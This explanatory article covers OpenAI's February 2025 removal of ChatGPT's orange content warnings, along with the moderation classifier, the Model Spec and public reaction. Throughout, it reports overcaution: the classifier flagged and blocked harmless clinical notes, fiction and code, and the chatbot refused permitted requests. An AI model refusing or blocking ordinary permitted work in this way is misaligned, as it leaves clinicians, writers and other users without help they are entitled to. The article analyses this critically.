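# OpenAI's February 2025 removal of ChatGPT's orange content warnings

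## What the orange warnings were and why users complained, 2022 to early 2025

In mid-February 2025, OpenAI removed most of the orange boxes that ChatGPT had shown beside messages that might break the company's rules. According to Mashable's *OpenAI strips warnings from ChatGPT, but its content policy hasn't changed* (2025), a spokesperson said that the chatbot's answers would stay the same and that the box would still appear in certain cases. That same week, OpenAI released a much longer edition of the Model Spec, its document setting out how its models should behave.

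ChatGPT had warnings of some kind from the start. When OpenAI (2022) launched the chatbot on 30 November 2022, it wrote that it was using its Moderation API, which checks text for harmful content, "to warn or block certain types of unsafe content". It expected the API to miss some harmful messages and flag some harmless ones "for now". It also asked users to report mistakes by the "external content filter", which it listed separately from bad answers by the chatbot. Either the filter or the chatbot itself could therefore cause problems for users.

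### What happened to a message

One model wrote the reply, and a second model, the moderation classifier, scored the text. The classifier's only output is a number for each of several categories, such as violence, sexual content or self-harm. If any number passes a threshold, the passage is flagged.

OpenAI's help page *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes what happens after a flag. The company says it runs an internal version of its moderation service on prompts, replies and uploaded files. When it finds a problem, it typically warns the user or blocks the reply. It may also stop the user from sharing the chat, and in rare cases of "egregious behavior" it may ban the account. The stored copy of the page dates from June 2026, more than a year after the removal, so it is weak evidence for the details of 2023 or 2024, but "warn or block" matches the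 launch post.

*Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with ChatGPT in the second half of 2023. After the full reply appeared, the interface put the prompt and the reply separately into one of three states. Most text stayed unchanged. Some turned orange, with a notice that began "This content may violate our content policy" and asked for feedback if the user thought it was an error. In the third state, the notice was red and the text disappeared. Flagged prompts still got a reply. In the thread *Clarifying Content Policy on Discussing Personal Experiences*, online by May 2024, a regular on OpenAI's developer forum similarly wrote that a medium score produced orange text and a high score removed the message.

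The outcomes are easier to distinguish with a hypothetical prompt from a nursing student: "Explain how a nurse should assess a patient who has cut themselves."

- **Warning.** The student gets the whole explanation, with an orange box next to the prompt or the reply. Nothing is missing.
- **Block.** The classifier's score is high enough that the system withholds the reply, or deletes it after the student has watched it appear. A red notice or an error message takes its place.
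- **Refusal.** The chatbot itself writes that it can't help with this. OpenAI trained it to turn down some requests, partly by having people rank its answers, and here it has turned down a harmless one. The classifier may have scored the exchange near zero, and there need be no box at all.

A frustrated user could fairly describe both blocks and refusals as "ChatGPT won't answer", and many complained about the orange warnings at the same time. OpenAI can hide an orange box by changing the interface, but a refusal goes away only if the chatbot behaves differently. Mahomed and colleagues also concluded that recent versions of GPT were increasingly filtering content as part of text generation itself, which would turn some blocks into refusals.

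### The moderation classifier

The classifier is older than ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE (2022) covered its release on 10 August 2022, when OpenAI gave developers free access to it so they could check text for sexual, hateful or violent content, or for promotion of self-harm, without building their own classifier.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's staff built the moderation model. They started from a small GPT model and replaced its last layer with eight separate outputs. Five cover sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three cover severe forms: sexual content involving minors, hate that threatens or calls for violence, and extremely graphic violence. The detailed instructions for labelling the training text exempted medical and sex-education material, hate speech quoted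 in order to comment on it, and neutral depictions of violence, so in principle the model should not have flagged them.

A passage often lacks the context needed to judge it. Markov and colleagues gave the example of "I will kill you", which their scheme labels as violence even though it might be unobjectionable in a story. They also found that single words could skew the model's scores. An earlier version rated "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The team added artificial training examples to correct this, but reported that "gay" could still raise the hate score and "her" the sexual score. Only about 5% of the training samples were not in English.

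The table shows accuracy figures from Markov and colleagues for the five main categories, along with how often each category appeared in a random sample of OpenAI's traffic from before ChatGPT.

| Category | Share of random samples | Accuracy (AUPRC) on public test data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual | 1.49% | 0.970 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 0.797 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 0.737 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 0.619 |
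| Self-harm | 0.09% | 0.807 |

AUPRC stands for "area under the precision-recall curve". Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of bad messages that the classifier flags. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall, so a perfect classifier scores 1. Some categories were harder to classify in real traffic. On a validation set drawn from that traffic, a version trained on labelled traffic scored 0.94 for sexual content but only 0.64 for violence, 0.62 for self-harm and 0.45 for harassment.

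These numbers are out of date, because on 26 September 2024 OpenAI released a successor built on GPT-4o, then its main model. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes the new classifier. It could judge images as well as text in some categories, and it had two new text categories for advice on violent and non-violent wrongdoing. OpenAI measured a 42% improvement on its internal test of 40 languages, with gains in 98% of them. It also calibrated the scores, so that a score of 0.8 should come closer to meaning an 80% chance of a violation. The upgrade applied to the service for developers. ChatGPT ran an internal version, and the announcement did not mention ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether or when its users benefited before OpenAI removed the orange boxes.

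The bias extended beyond one company. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024), a benchmark study of five moderation services and nine identity groups, found that the services wrongly flagged identity-related speech more often than other speech. The reasons for the flags followed stereotypes. For example, the services were more likely to flag text about disability for self-harm or health.

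### Why mistaken flags can outnumber correct ones

Even a good classifier will mostly flag harmless messages (false positives) if the content it looks for is rare enough. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose users send 1,000,000 messages and 10,000 of them (1%) break the rules. If the classifier catches 90% of those, it flags 9,000 messages correctly. If it also flags 2% of the 990,000 harmless messages, it makes 19,800 mistakes. About 69% of the 28,800 flags are then wrong, so a user who sees a warning has probably done nothing wrong, even though the classifier is right about 98% of harmless messages.

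In general, if a share *p* of messages breaks the rules, and the classifier flags a share *t* of those and a share *f* of the rest, then

share of flags that are mistaken = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *tp*].

With *t* at 90% and *f* at 2%, most flags are mistaken whenever fewer than about 2.2% of messages break the rules. In the random draw by Markov and colleagues, 3.4% of samples had at least one undesired label, which would make 39% of flags mistaken. For self-harm alone, at 0.09% of samples, the figure would be 96%. OpenAI has not published the real error rates for ChatGPT's warnings, so the true share is unknown. But these calculations suggest that the share of mistaken flags would be highest in the rarest categories, such as self-harm, which is the category a therapist or patient is most likely to trigger.

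OpenAI could have raised the threshold, which would have meant fewer wrong warnings but more missed harm. It prefers the opposite tradeoff for at least one product, the Playground, its test site for developers. In a July 2026 copy of the help page *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?*, the company writes that it tunes moderation to minimize missed harm and would rather "catch too much". If it set ChatGPT's thresholds the same way, it chose to accept a steady stream of wrong warnings.

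The arithmetic leaves out mistaken warnings on harmless requests whose content the classifier labeled correctly. Mahomed and colleagues tested the public moderation service on 81 real television scripts and nearly 10,000 that GPT models had written from plot summaries of 100 popular American shows. The service flagged 69% of the real scripts and about 18% of the generated ones, many of them for violence. It flagged half of the real scripts from shows rated TV-PG, a rating that only suggests parental guidance. The classifier was often right in a narrow sense, since a shootout is violent. But it could not detect that a writer asking for a shootout is doing nothing wrong, so making it more accurate at spotting violence would not help that writer.

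### Complaints before February 2025

OpenAI's forum, the OpenAI Developer Community, has many threads about flags. They show what kinds of messages set off the filter but not how often, because people whose messages went through had no reason to post. View counts don't show how often messages were flagged either, but they do suggest that the confusion was widespread. A forum listing gives 13,816 views for one thread, "Very confused about the content policy", last active in June 2024.

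Clinicians made some of the most concrete complaints. One wrote, between mid-May and early July 2024, that the warning "This content may violate our usage policies" "has crippled my ability to use GPT-4o". The clinician was using terms from the DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, and asking for summaries of long family assessments from child protection services. Such assessments describe what parents have done to children. It is unclear from the post whether ChatGPT still produced the summaries.

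A psychiatric provider, foreverlaur, was worse off. Their thread, *Usage Policy Content Violation*, dates from late 2024 or early 2025, judging by its number. They reported that ChatGPT put a warning on every attempt to improve intake notes, many of them about trauma, and then would not generate anything. The failure to generate sounds like a block, though it could have been a refusal. The provider was a paying customer who had sent in corrections for months and seen no change.

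This seems inconsistent with a later test of the upgraded public classifier. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 258 counselling transcripts, and it flagged only about 2%. It flagged too little, catching about 9% of the therapist responses that human annotators had marked as harmful or inappropriate, though some of those may have been bad counselling, for which it has no category. Perhaps ChatGPT's internal version was stricter or had not yet changed, or perhaps notes about trauma are harsher than an average counselling session, but the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

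By May 2024, another user, who started the thread *Clarifying Content Policy on Discussing Personal Experiences*, had been keeping a journal with ChatGPT, a variation on an exercise recommended in therapy. The user wrote about the emotional effects of childhood experiences and left out explicit details, but kept getting warnings. OpenAI then sent two emails threatening the account, the second after a conversation about *Crime and Punishment* and getting away with murder. The user asked the help desk for clarification and heard nothing for over a week. Another poster in the thread recalled being flagged for writing "life always ends in death" during some statistical analysis.

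Fiction writers met all three outcomes. In *Content Policy Flagging is getting out of hand*, also online by May 2024, a novelist who had seen orange boxes for months got a first red one, a **block**, over a scene in which a parrot escapes into a school cafeteria. When asked, the chatbot found nothing wrong with the scene. Its answer is poor evidence about the cause because, as another poster pointed out, ChatGPT tells neither the user nor the chatbot which category set off the flag. It does show that the chatbot and the flagging system disagreed about the same text. In *Violation of content usage guidelines*, posted by early July 2024, a user who wanted a bar shootout for a space western complained about **warnings** and said it was nearly impossible to get GPT to write the scene, which sounds more like a **refusal**.

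In autumn 2024 a programmer pasted ordinary Python code into o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering. The programmer reported in *How to repot false flags of violating usage policy?* that both returned only a notice that the request "was flagged as potentially violating our usage policy", while GPT-4o answered normally. Removing the orange warnings would not have fixed this, because the request was blocked outright.

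## What OpenAI changed in February 2025 and the reasons it gave

OpenAI published the expanded Model Spec on Wednesday, 12 February 2025. The announcement, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), covers how the company wants its models to behave and doesn't mention the orange warnings. News of those came later that week, in posts on X by three employees:

- Laurentia Romaniuk, a member of the model behavior team, announced that the orange warnings were gone and spoke of "gratuitous/unexplainable denials".
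- Joanne Jang, who led that team, asked users to report refusals they disagreed with.
- Nick Turley, the head of product for ChatGPT, was "excited to roll back many unnecessary warnings in the UI", meaning the user interface. Turley wanted people to be able to use ChatGPT as they see fit, as long as they obey the law and don't harm themselves or others.

The Dominican news site Diario Digital published the Spanish agency Europa Press's account of Romaniuk's and Turley's posts. The English quotations come from Shapiro's *OpenAI Removes Content Warnings from ChatGPT to Reduce Denials* (2025). Shapiro wrote the article with help from ChatGPT, so the quoted wording may not be exact. The technology site Tecnobits paraphrases the same purpose as reducing unnecessary rejections.

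OpenAI also said that removing the warnings did not change how the model responds, as Shapiro reports. According to AIChief's *OpenAI Eliminates ChatGPT Warning Messages Amid User Feedback*, the chatbot would go on refusing some questions, including ones that promote harm or falsehoods. The change was therefore narrow:

| Part of ChatGPT | February 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Orange warning | OpenAI removed it in most cases |
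| Block, with its red notice | Stayed |
| Refusal | Stayed, and staff asked users for examples they disagreed with |
| Moderation classifier | OpenAI announced no change |

Users who saw an orange box normally got an answer too, but some coverage confused the warnings with refusals. *Model Specs*, from the German technology site heise online, described the old warnings as notices that the user had asked about something the chatbot doesn't answer.

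### Whether removing a warning can reduce refusals

Taken literally, the reason Romaniuk gave doesn't fit the change, because an orange warning doesn't deny anyone an answer.

Suppose that 100 people run into trouble with harmless requests (the numbers are invented). Eighty get an answer with an orange warning box beside it, 12 have their answer blocked, and 8 get a refusal. If OpenAI hides the orange boxes and changes nothing else, 80 people no longer see a warning, but the other 20 still have no answer. The psychiatric provider whose intake notes drew a warning and then no output might have stopped seeing the warning, but would still have had no notes.

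One outlet, Tecnobits, reported that OpenAI had also relaxed some automatic blocks, which would have directly reduced denials. OpenAI's statement about the model's responses doesn't quite rule this out, because blocks come from the system around the model. But Tecnobits's report was secondhand, and Diario Digital reported that red boxes and messages like "Sorry, I won't" were still there. It seems more likely that the blocks didn't change.

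Turley's reason, that the warnings were unnecessary, holds up better. It requires only that users were better off without them, and there is a good case that they were. The magazine Success reported on 18 February that the orange alerts often appeared needlessly and users found them intrusive. A mistaken warning feels like an accusation, and the user can't do much about it without knowing which rule is at issue. Some users, like the one who kept a journal with ChatGPT, also had reason to fear for their accounts.

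The boxes may also have indirectly kept people from getting answers. Someone who saw one might have given up on a harmless conversation, or reworded a request until it was too vague to be useful. Hiding the box would help that person, who might well describe the result as fewer denials. OpenAI gave no figures on how often this happened.

The most charitable reading of "denials" is that it described a larger project, and removing the warnings was the easy part. Jang's request fits this reading. If staff collected bad refusals and trained later models on them, the training would reduce refusals, rather than the removal of the warnings.

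The removal also ended a source of feedback, which the posts didn't mention. The orange notice had asked users for feedback if they thought it was a mistake, so it collected reports of false positives as they happened, attached to the text that had caused them. A call for examples on X reaches only people who follow OpenAI's staff there, and it can't turn up false positives that users no longer see.

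### What the new Model Spec asked of the models

The Model Spec covers when the chatbot itself should refuse, which the removal of the warnings did not change. It sets out a "chain of command" for the model to follow when instructions conflict, with the platform (OpenAI) first, then the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user. Most of the Spec's rules are defaults that developers and users can override, but a smaller set of platform-level rules applies to everyone.

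OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives two examples of how this works. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the request conflicts with a hard safety rule, and the model follows the rule. If a user asks the chatbot to roast them, the request conflicts with a default against abusive language, but the model generally does as the user asks because an explicit instruction outranks that default. Before refusing, the model therefore has to work out whether a rule applies and how much authority it has.

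The hard rules on safety are in a chapter called "Stay in bounds". OpenAI intended the 2025 version to cover every reason it wants its models to refuse a request. If the list is complete, a refusal for any other reason is a mistake by OpenAI's own standard, and a user who reports one in response to Jang's appeal on X can point to the document. OpenAI later gave this as one purpose of the Spec, writing that a public target helps people tell whether a behavior is "a bug or a feature".

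Even with a complete list of reasons for refusing, a model can make many bad refusals, because it can apply a listed reason to the wrong case. For example, it could cite harm prevention, which is on the list, to refuse the nursing student who asks how to assess a patient with self-inflicted cuts, even though that reason doesn't apply to the student's question.

The Spec also sorts disallowed content into three kinds, with examples that Diario Digital summarized:

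- Prohibited content, such as sexual material involving minors. The model should never produce it, even by reworking text that the user supplied.
- Restricted content, such as hazardous information or confidential personal data. The model shouldn't add any, but it may summarize or translate what the user has already provided.
- Sensitive content, such as erotica or gore. The model should avoid it except where the context makes it appropriate, for example in education, medicine or history.

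Further rules cover hatred and harassment aimed at protected groups, help with illegal acts, and encouragement to self-harm.

The exceptions for context would have mattered to many who complained on OpenAI's forum. For example, a clinician summarizing a child protection assessment has an obvious medical purpose, which a chatbot can often infer from the conversation. But the Spec is a set of instructions for the chatbot, so even if the chatbot followed it perfectly and wrote the summary, the classifier could still flag or block it.

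### Intellectual freedom and its limits

OpenAI presented the new edition as a commitment to "intellectual freedom", meaning that AI should let people explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions". No idea is inherently off limits for discussion, provided the model isn't causing significant harm to the user or anyone else. The company encourages its models to answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully, without promoting an agenda. The models should still never give detailed instructions for building a bomb or violating someone's privacy.

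In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan, including the heavy regulation the company would face, and counts it as a violation if the model first asks the user to justify the business ethically. Asking for a justification is a different failure from refusing, since the user may still get the plan. It is rather like an orange warning, which accompanied an answer but hinted that the person shouldn't have asked.

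The model can discuss an idea without endorsing it. heise online joked that users who wanted to see the world as a disc should soon be able to, then noted that ChatGPT still called the flat Earth and lizard people conspiracy narratives. Those answers are consistent with the Spec's new text, under which the model should be objective by default, but they are weak evidence of the Spec's effects because publishing it did not immediately change how ChatGPT behaved, according to The Verge.

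OpenAI wrote in 2026 that it usually aims the Model Spec zero to three months ahead of its models' current behavior, and that training may lag behind the text. Training can also teach behavior that contradicts the Spec, and it can't cover every situation users create. By OpenAI's own account, neither hiding the warnings nor publishing the Spec had yet made ChatGPT more willing to answer in the week of the announcements.

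### The adherence test and the pilot

OpenAI offered some evidence that its models were following the Spec more closely. It used models to generate difficult prompts for each principle in the Spec and had experts review them. OpenAI reported "significant improvements" over its best system from May 2024. It thought most of the difference came from better alignment and some from changes in the rules.

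The comparison is a little unfair to the older model. A model from May 2024 might decline a request because the rules at the time discouraged answering it, then lose a point under rules that OpenAI wrote nine months later. OpenAI acknowledged this effect when it published a broader set of tests in 2026, and called it small.

For anyone interested in refusals, the test's omissions are a bigger problem. Hard prompts can show where a model fails, but not how often ordinary users get a refusal they shouldn't. An overall adherence score also combines many kinds of behavior, so it could rise because a model had become more accurate or better at following instructions, even if it refused just as many harmless requests. The test covers the model but not the moderation classifier, so it can't show how many orange warnings were false positives or how many blocks remained. OpenAI released the prompts,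 which lets outsiders rerun the test on the model, but doing so still wouldn't evaluate the classifier.

The company also ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed and gave their opinions on model behavior and proposed rules. OpenAI said that early findings had directly informed some changes to the Spec, but it didn't say which ones in the announcement. It conceded that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. The studies are some evidence that OpenAI consulted people outside the company about its rules for the model, but not that users wanted the warnings gone, since the company did not describe asking about them.

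### What connects the Spec to the removal

The timing suggests a connection between the removal and the Spec, as do the people involved and the wording. Romaniuk and Jang both worked on model behavior, which is the subject of the Spec. Turley's condition that users obey the law and avoid harming themselves or others is close to the Spec's condition on free discussion, and "unnecessary warnings" is similar to "arbitrary restrictions".

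This makes a shared outlook likely, but it doesn't show that OpenAI removed the warnings to carry out the Spec, and the Spec's scope counts against that idea. OpenAI describes the Spec as covering the model and not the whole product, which also includes monitoring and the enforcement of its Usage Policies. The orange warnings belong to those other parts of the product. OpenAI could have published the same Spec and kept every warning, or removed the warnings a year earlier under the previous version.

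According to The Verge, OpenAI said it updated its Model Spec, first published in May 2024, because of feedback and research progress since then. Complaints about overcaution could have led independently to both the update and the removal of the warnings. Some observers suspected political motives instead.

### Jang's essay of March 2025

The team explained its reasoning most fully six weeks later, when writing about a different product. OpenAI had just added image generation to ChatGPT through GPT-4o, and *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025) explains why the rules were looser than before. The developer and blogger Simon Willison linked to the essay on 27 March in an entry with the same title (Willison, 2025). He highlighted its central claim that OpenAI was moving from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world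 harm.

Jang argues that the staff of an AI company are badly placed to decide what others may create, because they repeatedly discover after a launch that people use a product in ways they had never imagined. Broad restrictions feel safest to them and are also the easiest to write. But Jang thinks this leads to a biased comparison, in which a small everyday benefit, such as a better meme, must outweigh a hypothetical worst case. The losses from refusing are harder to see because they are things people never got to make.

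The essay then goes through several decisions:

- For public figures, OpenAI didn't want to judge who was important enough to protect, so it created a list through which anyone the model can depict may opt out.
- For "offensive" content, the staff asked themselves whether their discomfort came from a risk of harm or from personal taste. The model had previously refused to make someone in a picture heavier, or to make their eyes look more Asian, which implied that there was something offensive about those traits.
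- For hate symbols such as swastikas, OpenAI decided against a complete ban because they appear in educational and cultural material. It was still working on technical methods to identify harmful uses.
- For anyone under 18, it chose stricter protections.

The refused edits are the most persuasive example, because the refusal itself did some harm. A similar argument applies to the orange warnings, although Jang doesn't mention them. A warning beside someone's account of their childhood can suggest that the experience is improper to talk about, whatever OpenAI meant by it.

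The argument is weaker where it depends on telling harmful uses from harmless ones. Jang credits the looser policies partly to "more precise technical levers", yet the passage on hate symbols describes methods that OpenAI was still developing. If those methods aren't good enough, a company that gives up a blanket refusal will let through some of the harm it wanted to stop. The essay gives no error rates or estimates of harm, so readers can't judge the trade-off. The opt-out list also requires the person depicted to know that it exists and act in time. One commenter asked how this would work for people who aren't public figures.

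Jang expected some people to see the changes as OpenAI lowering its safety standards, and thought that view was unfair to the research and debate behind them. Jang also expected the looser rules to change, writing of "when (not if!)" they would, and saw revising them after real-world feedback as the point of releasing products gradually.

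## How observers judged the change in 2025

Some observers thought OpenAI was lowering its safety standards, as Jang had expected. Others were relieved, and several suspected political motives. Nearly all were judging the Model Spec. They gave the orange warnings a sentence or two, if they mentioned them at all, so readers can easily mistake their opinions of the Spec for opinions about the warnings.

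According to Mashable, an OpenAI spokesperson said that removing the warnings didn't reflect the updated Model Spec and was a decision about how the company communicates its content policies to users.

### Relief at fewer restrictions

BGR's *ChatGPT AI will finally start covering controversial topics* (2025) came out the day after the Spec and doesn't mention the warnings. Its writer, Chris Smith, welcomed a ChatGPT that could address controversial questions while keeping its guardrails. Smith also thought the timing was good for OpenAI. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just alarmed the industry with a cheap and capable chatbot, but it censored its answers in real time to suit the Chinese government. That gave OpenAI a commercial reason to advertise openness, although Smith didn't give this as the explanation for the change.

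*OpenAI Announces ChatGPT Now Has Fewer Limits and More Freedom* (Success, 2025), the magazine article that had called the orange alerts needless, was unusual in covering both their removal and the new Spec. It presented the Spec as an effort to boost transparency and eliminate bias, much as OpenAI did.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left, also praised the Spec. He liked that several rules which had looked arbitrary in the first edition now followed from broader principles.

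We can learn little from this about the clinicians and novelists who had complained on OpenAI's forum. Their posts from before February are still the best evidence that users wanted the orange warnings removed.

### Suspicion of a political motive

Several of President Trump's Silicon Valley allies, including David Sacks, Marc Andreessen and Elon Musk, had long accused AI companies of building chatbots that suppress conservative views. Tech Edition's *OpenAI moves to loosen ChatGPT restrictions* recounts one of their examples, in which ChatGPT refused to write a poem about Trump but wrote one about Joe Biden. The American Bazaar reported secondhand that Sacks claimed ChatGPT was "programmed to be woke". Musk also had a competing interest, since he ran a rival AI company and had just led a bid to buy OpenAI.

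By February 2025 these critics had influence in Washington. Trump took office on 20 January, with Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and OpenAI published the Spec 23 days later. ITdaily, a European trade site, compared the Spec with Mark Zuckerberg's decision to stop fact-checking at Meta. heise online thought OpenAI's language suited an industry that was trying to get close to Trump, and noted that Meta was paying him $25 million and X $10 million over the suspension of his accounts after the Capitol riot. Both outlets were judging the Spec, though heise online mentioned the warnings in one line.

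Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, was more careful. On the day of the release he posted on X that he "would not be shocked" to find some "trying to impress the new administration" in the Spec, at least in its timing and framing, though he said he hadn't read it in full. He reasoned that all companies now had an incentive to do this. Brundage was already a critic of OpenAI, and in March he accused it of rewriting the history of its release of GPT-2, an early model (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He knew the company well, but his post was a guess about incentives, and he didn't claim to know how OpenAI had made the decision.

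The case is circumstantial, since none of these commentators produced an internal message or an insider's account that tied either change to the administration. OpenAI denied a political motive and said it had long believed in giving users more control. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (July 2025) again presented objectivity as ChatGPT's default and pointed to the public Spec as a way for anyone to check.

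Some evidence supports the denial. As Mashable pointed out, the previous Spec contained the same sentence about believing in intellectual freedom, and OpenAI published that edition in May 2024, six months before the election. Complaints about political bias in ChatGPT also went back to at least February 2023, so the company had reasons to act whoever was president. But this doesn't explain why it made intellectual freedom the headline of the release in February 2025. It seems plausible that politics affected how OpenAI presented the Spec, but it is harder to tell whether politics affected the rules.

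Politics explains the removal of the warnings less well. Sacks and Musk were complaining about slanted answers and one-sided refusals, and hate is the only one of the classifier's main categories that often overlaps with political argument. Most of the people who complained about the boxes on the forum were trying to summarize a family assessment or write a shootout. OpenAI may have hidden the boxes as an easy way to look less censorious, especially if, as Tech Edition reports, it regarded the change as cosmetic, but a cosmetic change would fit almost any motive.

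Some reviewers doubted that the new rules were neutral. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* accepted the Spec's model answer to whether Black lives matter, which is to say yes and explain the slogan and the movement. It objected to the answer to the follow-up, "Don't all lives matter?", where the assistant again agrees. People often use "all lives matter" to rebut "Black lives matter", so an answer that simply agrees can leave out context that the Spec requires elsewhere.

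### The OECD entry and fears of misuse

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that sorts news about AI into incidents, where harm has happened, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The OECD filed OpenAI's loosening of ChatGPT's content rules as a hazard, under the title *OpenAI loosens ChatGPT content rules with adult mode, reduces censorship*. The possible harms in the entry include abusive sexual content, revenge porn and privacy violations, and it lists children among those who could be affected. It doesn't mention the orange warnings.

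This is weaker evidence of official concern than it looks, because a program wrote the summary and the reasoning, and the OECD attaches a notice that the information doesn't represent its official views. The summary also makes a serious mistake in saying that OpenAI had introduced an "adult mode". In the Spec, as quoted by InsideHook, OpenAI wrote only that it was "exploring" how to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate contexts. Eight months later, Sam Altman was still announcing erotica for verified adults as a future feature, according to Nolan (2025) in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*.

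The mistake may have come from the press. Slashdot reposted an Ars Technica report under the headline *OpenAI Eases Content Restrictions For ChatGPT With New 'Grown-Up Mode'*, which makes the mode sound like a finished feature. The report also described the Spec as allowing erotica and gore "without warnings" in appropriate contexts. A reader who had just heard that the orange boxes were gone could easily have assumed that the two changes were the same.

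The worry is reasonable even if the entry is poor. An April comment from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2025), made it more concrete, arguing that ChatGPT's new image generator would make deepfakes easier and citing the Spec as part of a wider shift in attitudes to moderation. It also observed that politicians seemed not to have used the opt-out for their likenesses, or not to know it existed. This argument counts against the looser image rules but hardly at all against removing the warnings, since that produced no new images.

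### Mowshowitz on refusals and sensitive content

The most detailed criticism of the Spec came from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, who went through it rule by rule. He thought it was a good document and clearly better than the first edition. He was pleased that only one kind of content, sexual material involving minors, was prohibited outright, and he agreed with the emphasis on intellectual freedom. Most of his objections on sensitive content were that OpenAI hadn't gone far enough:

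- **Erotica and gore.** In one of OpenAI's examples the user plainly wants an explicit continuation of a story, and the assistant is supposed to withhold it. Mowshowitz would make the restriction a mere guideline, so that such material never turns up uninvited but an adult can ask for it.
- **Dangerous information.** The Spec forbids detailed, actionable steps, such as quantities and temperatures for making methamphetamine, and allows a general overview. Mowshowitz thought this was the wrong test. He would ask whether the answer makes the harm substantially easier than it would be if every AI refused.
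- **Suspicious wording.** The assistant may refuse a request that it would have granted in more innocent words. One of the Spec's examples comes down to the volume of a sphere, which anyone can get by asking for just that.
- **Mental health.** The rule is to support the user, and users can supposedly override it. But in the first example, someone wants to starve themselves and hide it, and the assistant's reply suggests that no instruction would change its mind. Mowshowitz suspected that OpenAI had put the rule at the wrong level of authority.

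Mowshowitz's point about suspicious wording is the most relevant to the orange warnings. He argued that refusing a request because its wording looks suspicious in effect tells people to look less suspicious and try again, which trains them to be deceptive. He conceded that this only adds one more way to get refused. People can learn the same lesson from a warning box beside an innocent question, but removing the boxes did not change the refusals he was describing.

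He also complained that OpenAI's examples were too easy. When a request is bad for three reasons at once, the right answer is obvious, so the example doesn't show where the line is. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the Spec to contest a refusal, because the disputed cases are near the line.

Mowshowitz agreed with the Spec's rule that the model should never refuse unless the chain of command requires it, but only for the discussion of ideas. As a general principle, the rule filled him with "dread", because whoever controls the top-level instructions could then direct the model to do anything it is capable of. He wanted a model that writes erotica for adults but still has some reason of its own to refuse to help cause a catastrophe.

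He mentioned the warnings once, in passing, when he said that people did get explicit erotica out of ChatGPT, but only by breaking the terms of service and "blowing past warnings". The boxes had not been much of an obstacle, at least for those users.

### What a warning does for its reader

Mowshowitz also didn't much mind another kind of warning, the statement that a chatbot isn't a doctor or a lawyer, if it came with a real answer. Some medical researchers considered this warning much more important than he did, and in 2025 they found that it was disappearing.

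Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested models released between 2022 and 2025. They used 500 questions of the kind patients type into search engines, along with 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions. They submitted each item to each model three times between February and April 2025, then searched the answers for explicit statements that the model wasn't medically qualified or couldn't replace professional advice.

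For the medical questions, the share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for those of 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. These are the rates for OpenAI's models that the paper reports separately:

| OpenAI model | Medical questions | Mammograms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2022) | 26.3% | – |
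| GPT-4 (2023) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | 14.7% | 34% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | – | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | – | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | – | 0% |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 0% | 0% |

Sharma and colleagues reported that the rate of disclaimers across all image types and companies fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure looks wrong, because one of the four models from that year, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, still gave disclaimers on 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Averaging the four models' rates gives about 10%. The decline at OpenAI is clear whichever figure is used.

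Even when disclaimers were common, they had rarely appeared where they were most needed. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached one to 80.7% of its answers on mental health but to only 0.3% of those on drug safety and interactions, where a wrong answer can lead to poisoning. Sharma and colleagues also found that models that read images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). They considered this dangerous because even an accurate model is no substitute for a doctor. They want disclaimers to be compulsory and to vary with the seriousness of the case.

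Their strict definition of a disclaimer excluded "I suggest you consult your physician", because that advice doesn't mention the model's limits. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) did count such advice in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. They put 227 real patient queries to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers included advice to see a professional. Grok 3 gave explicit or urgent referrals in 89% of its answers, though it had given no disclaimers in the earlier study. So chatbots' answers mostly no longer included disclaimers, but they still referred people to doctors.

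Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved in the disclaimer study, thought companies might be dropping disclaimers to win trust as they compete for users. "It's increasing the usage," he told O'Donnell in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*. People worry less about false medical advice when no disclaimer reminds them of the risk, and Pataranutaporn's own research had found that they already trust chatbots too much on health. He added that leaving the judgment to users frees companies from the obligation to be right. This motive is plausible, but he gave no usage figures.

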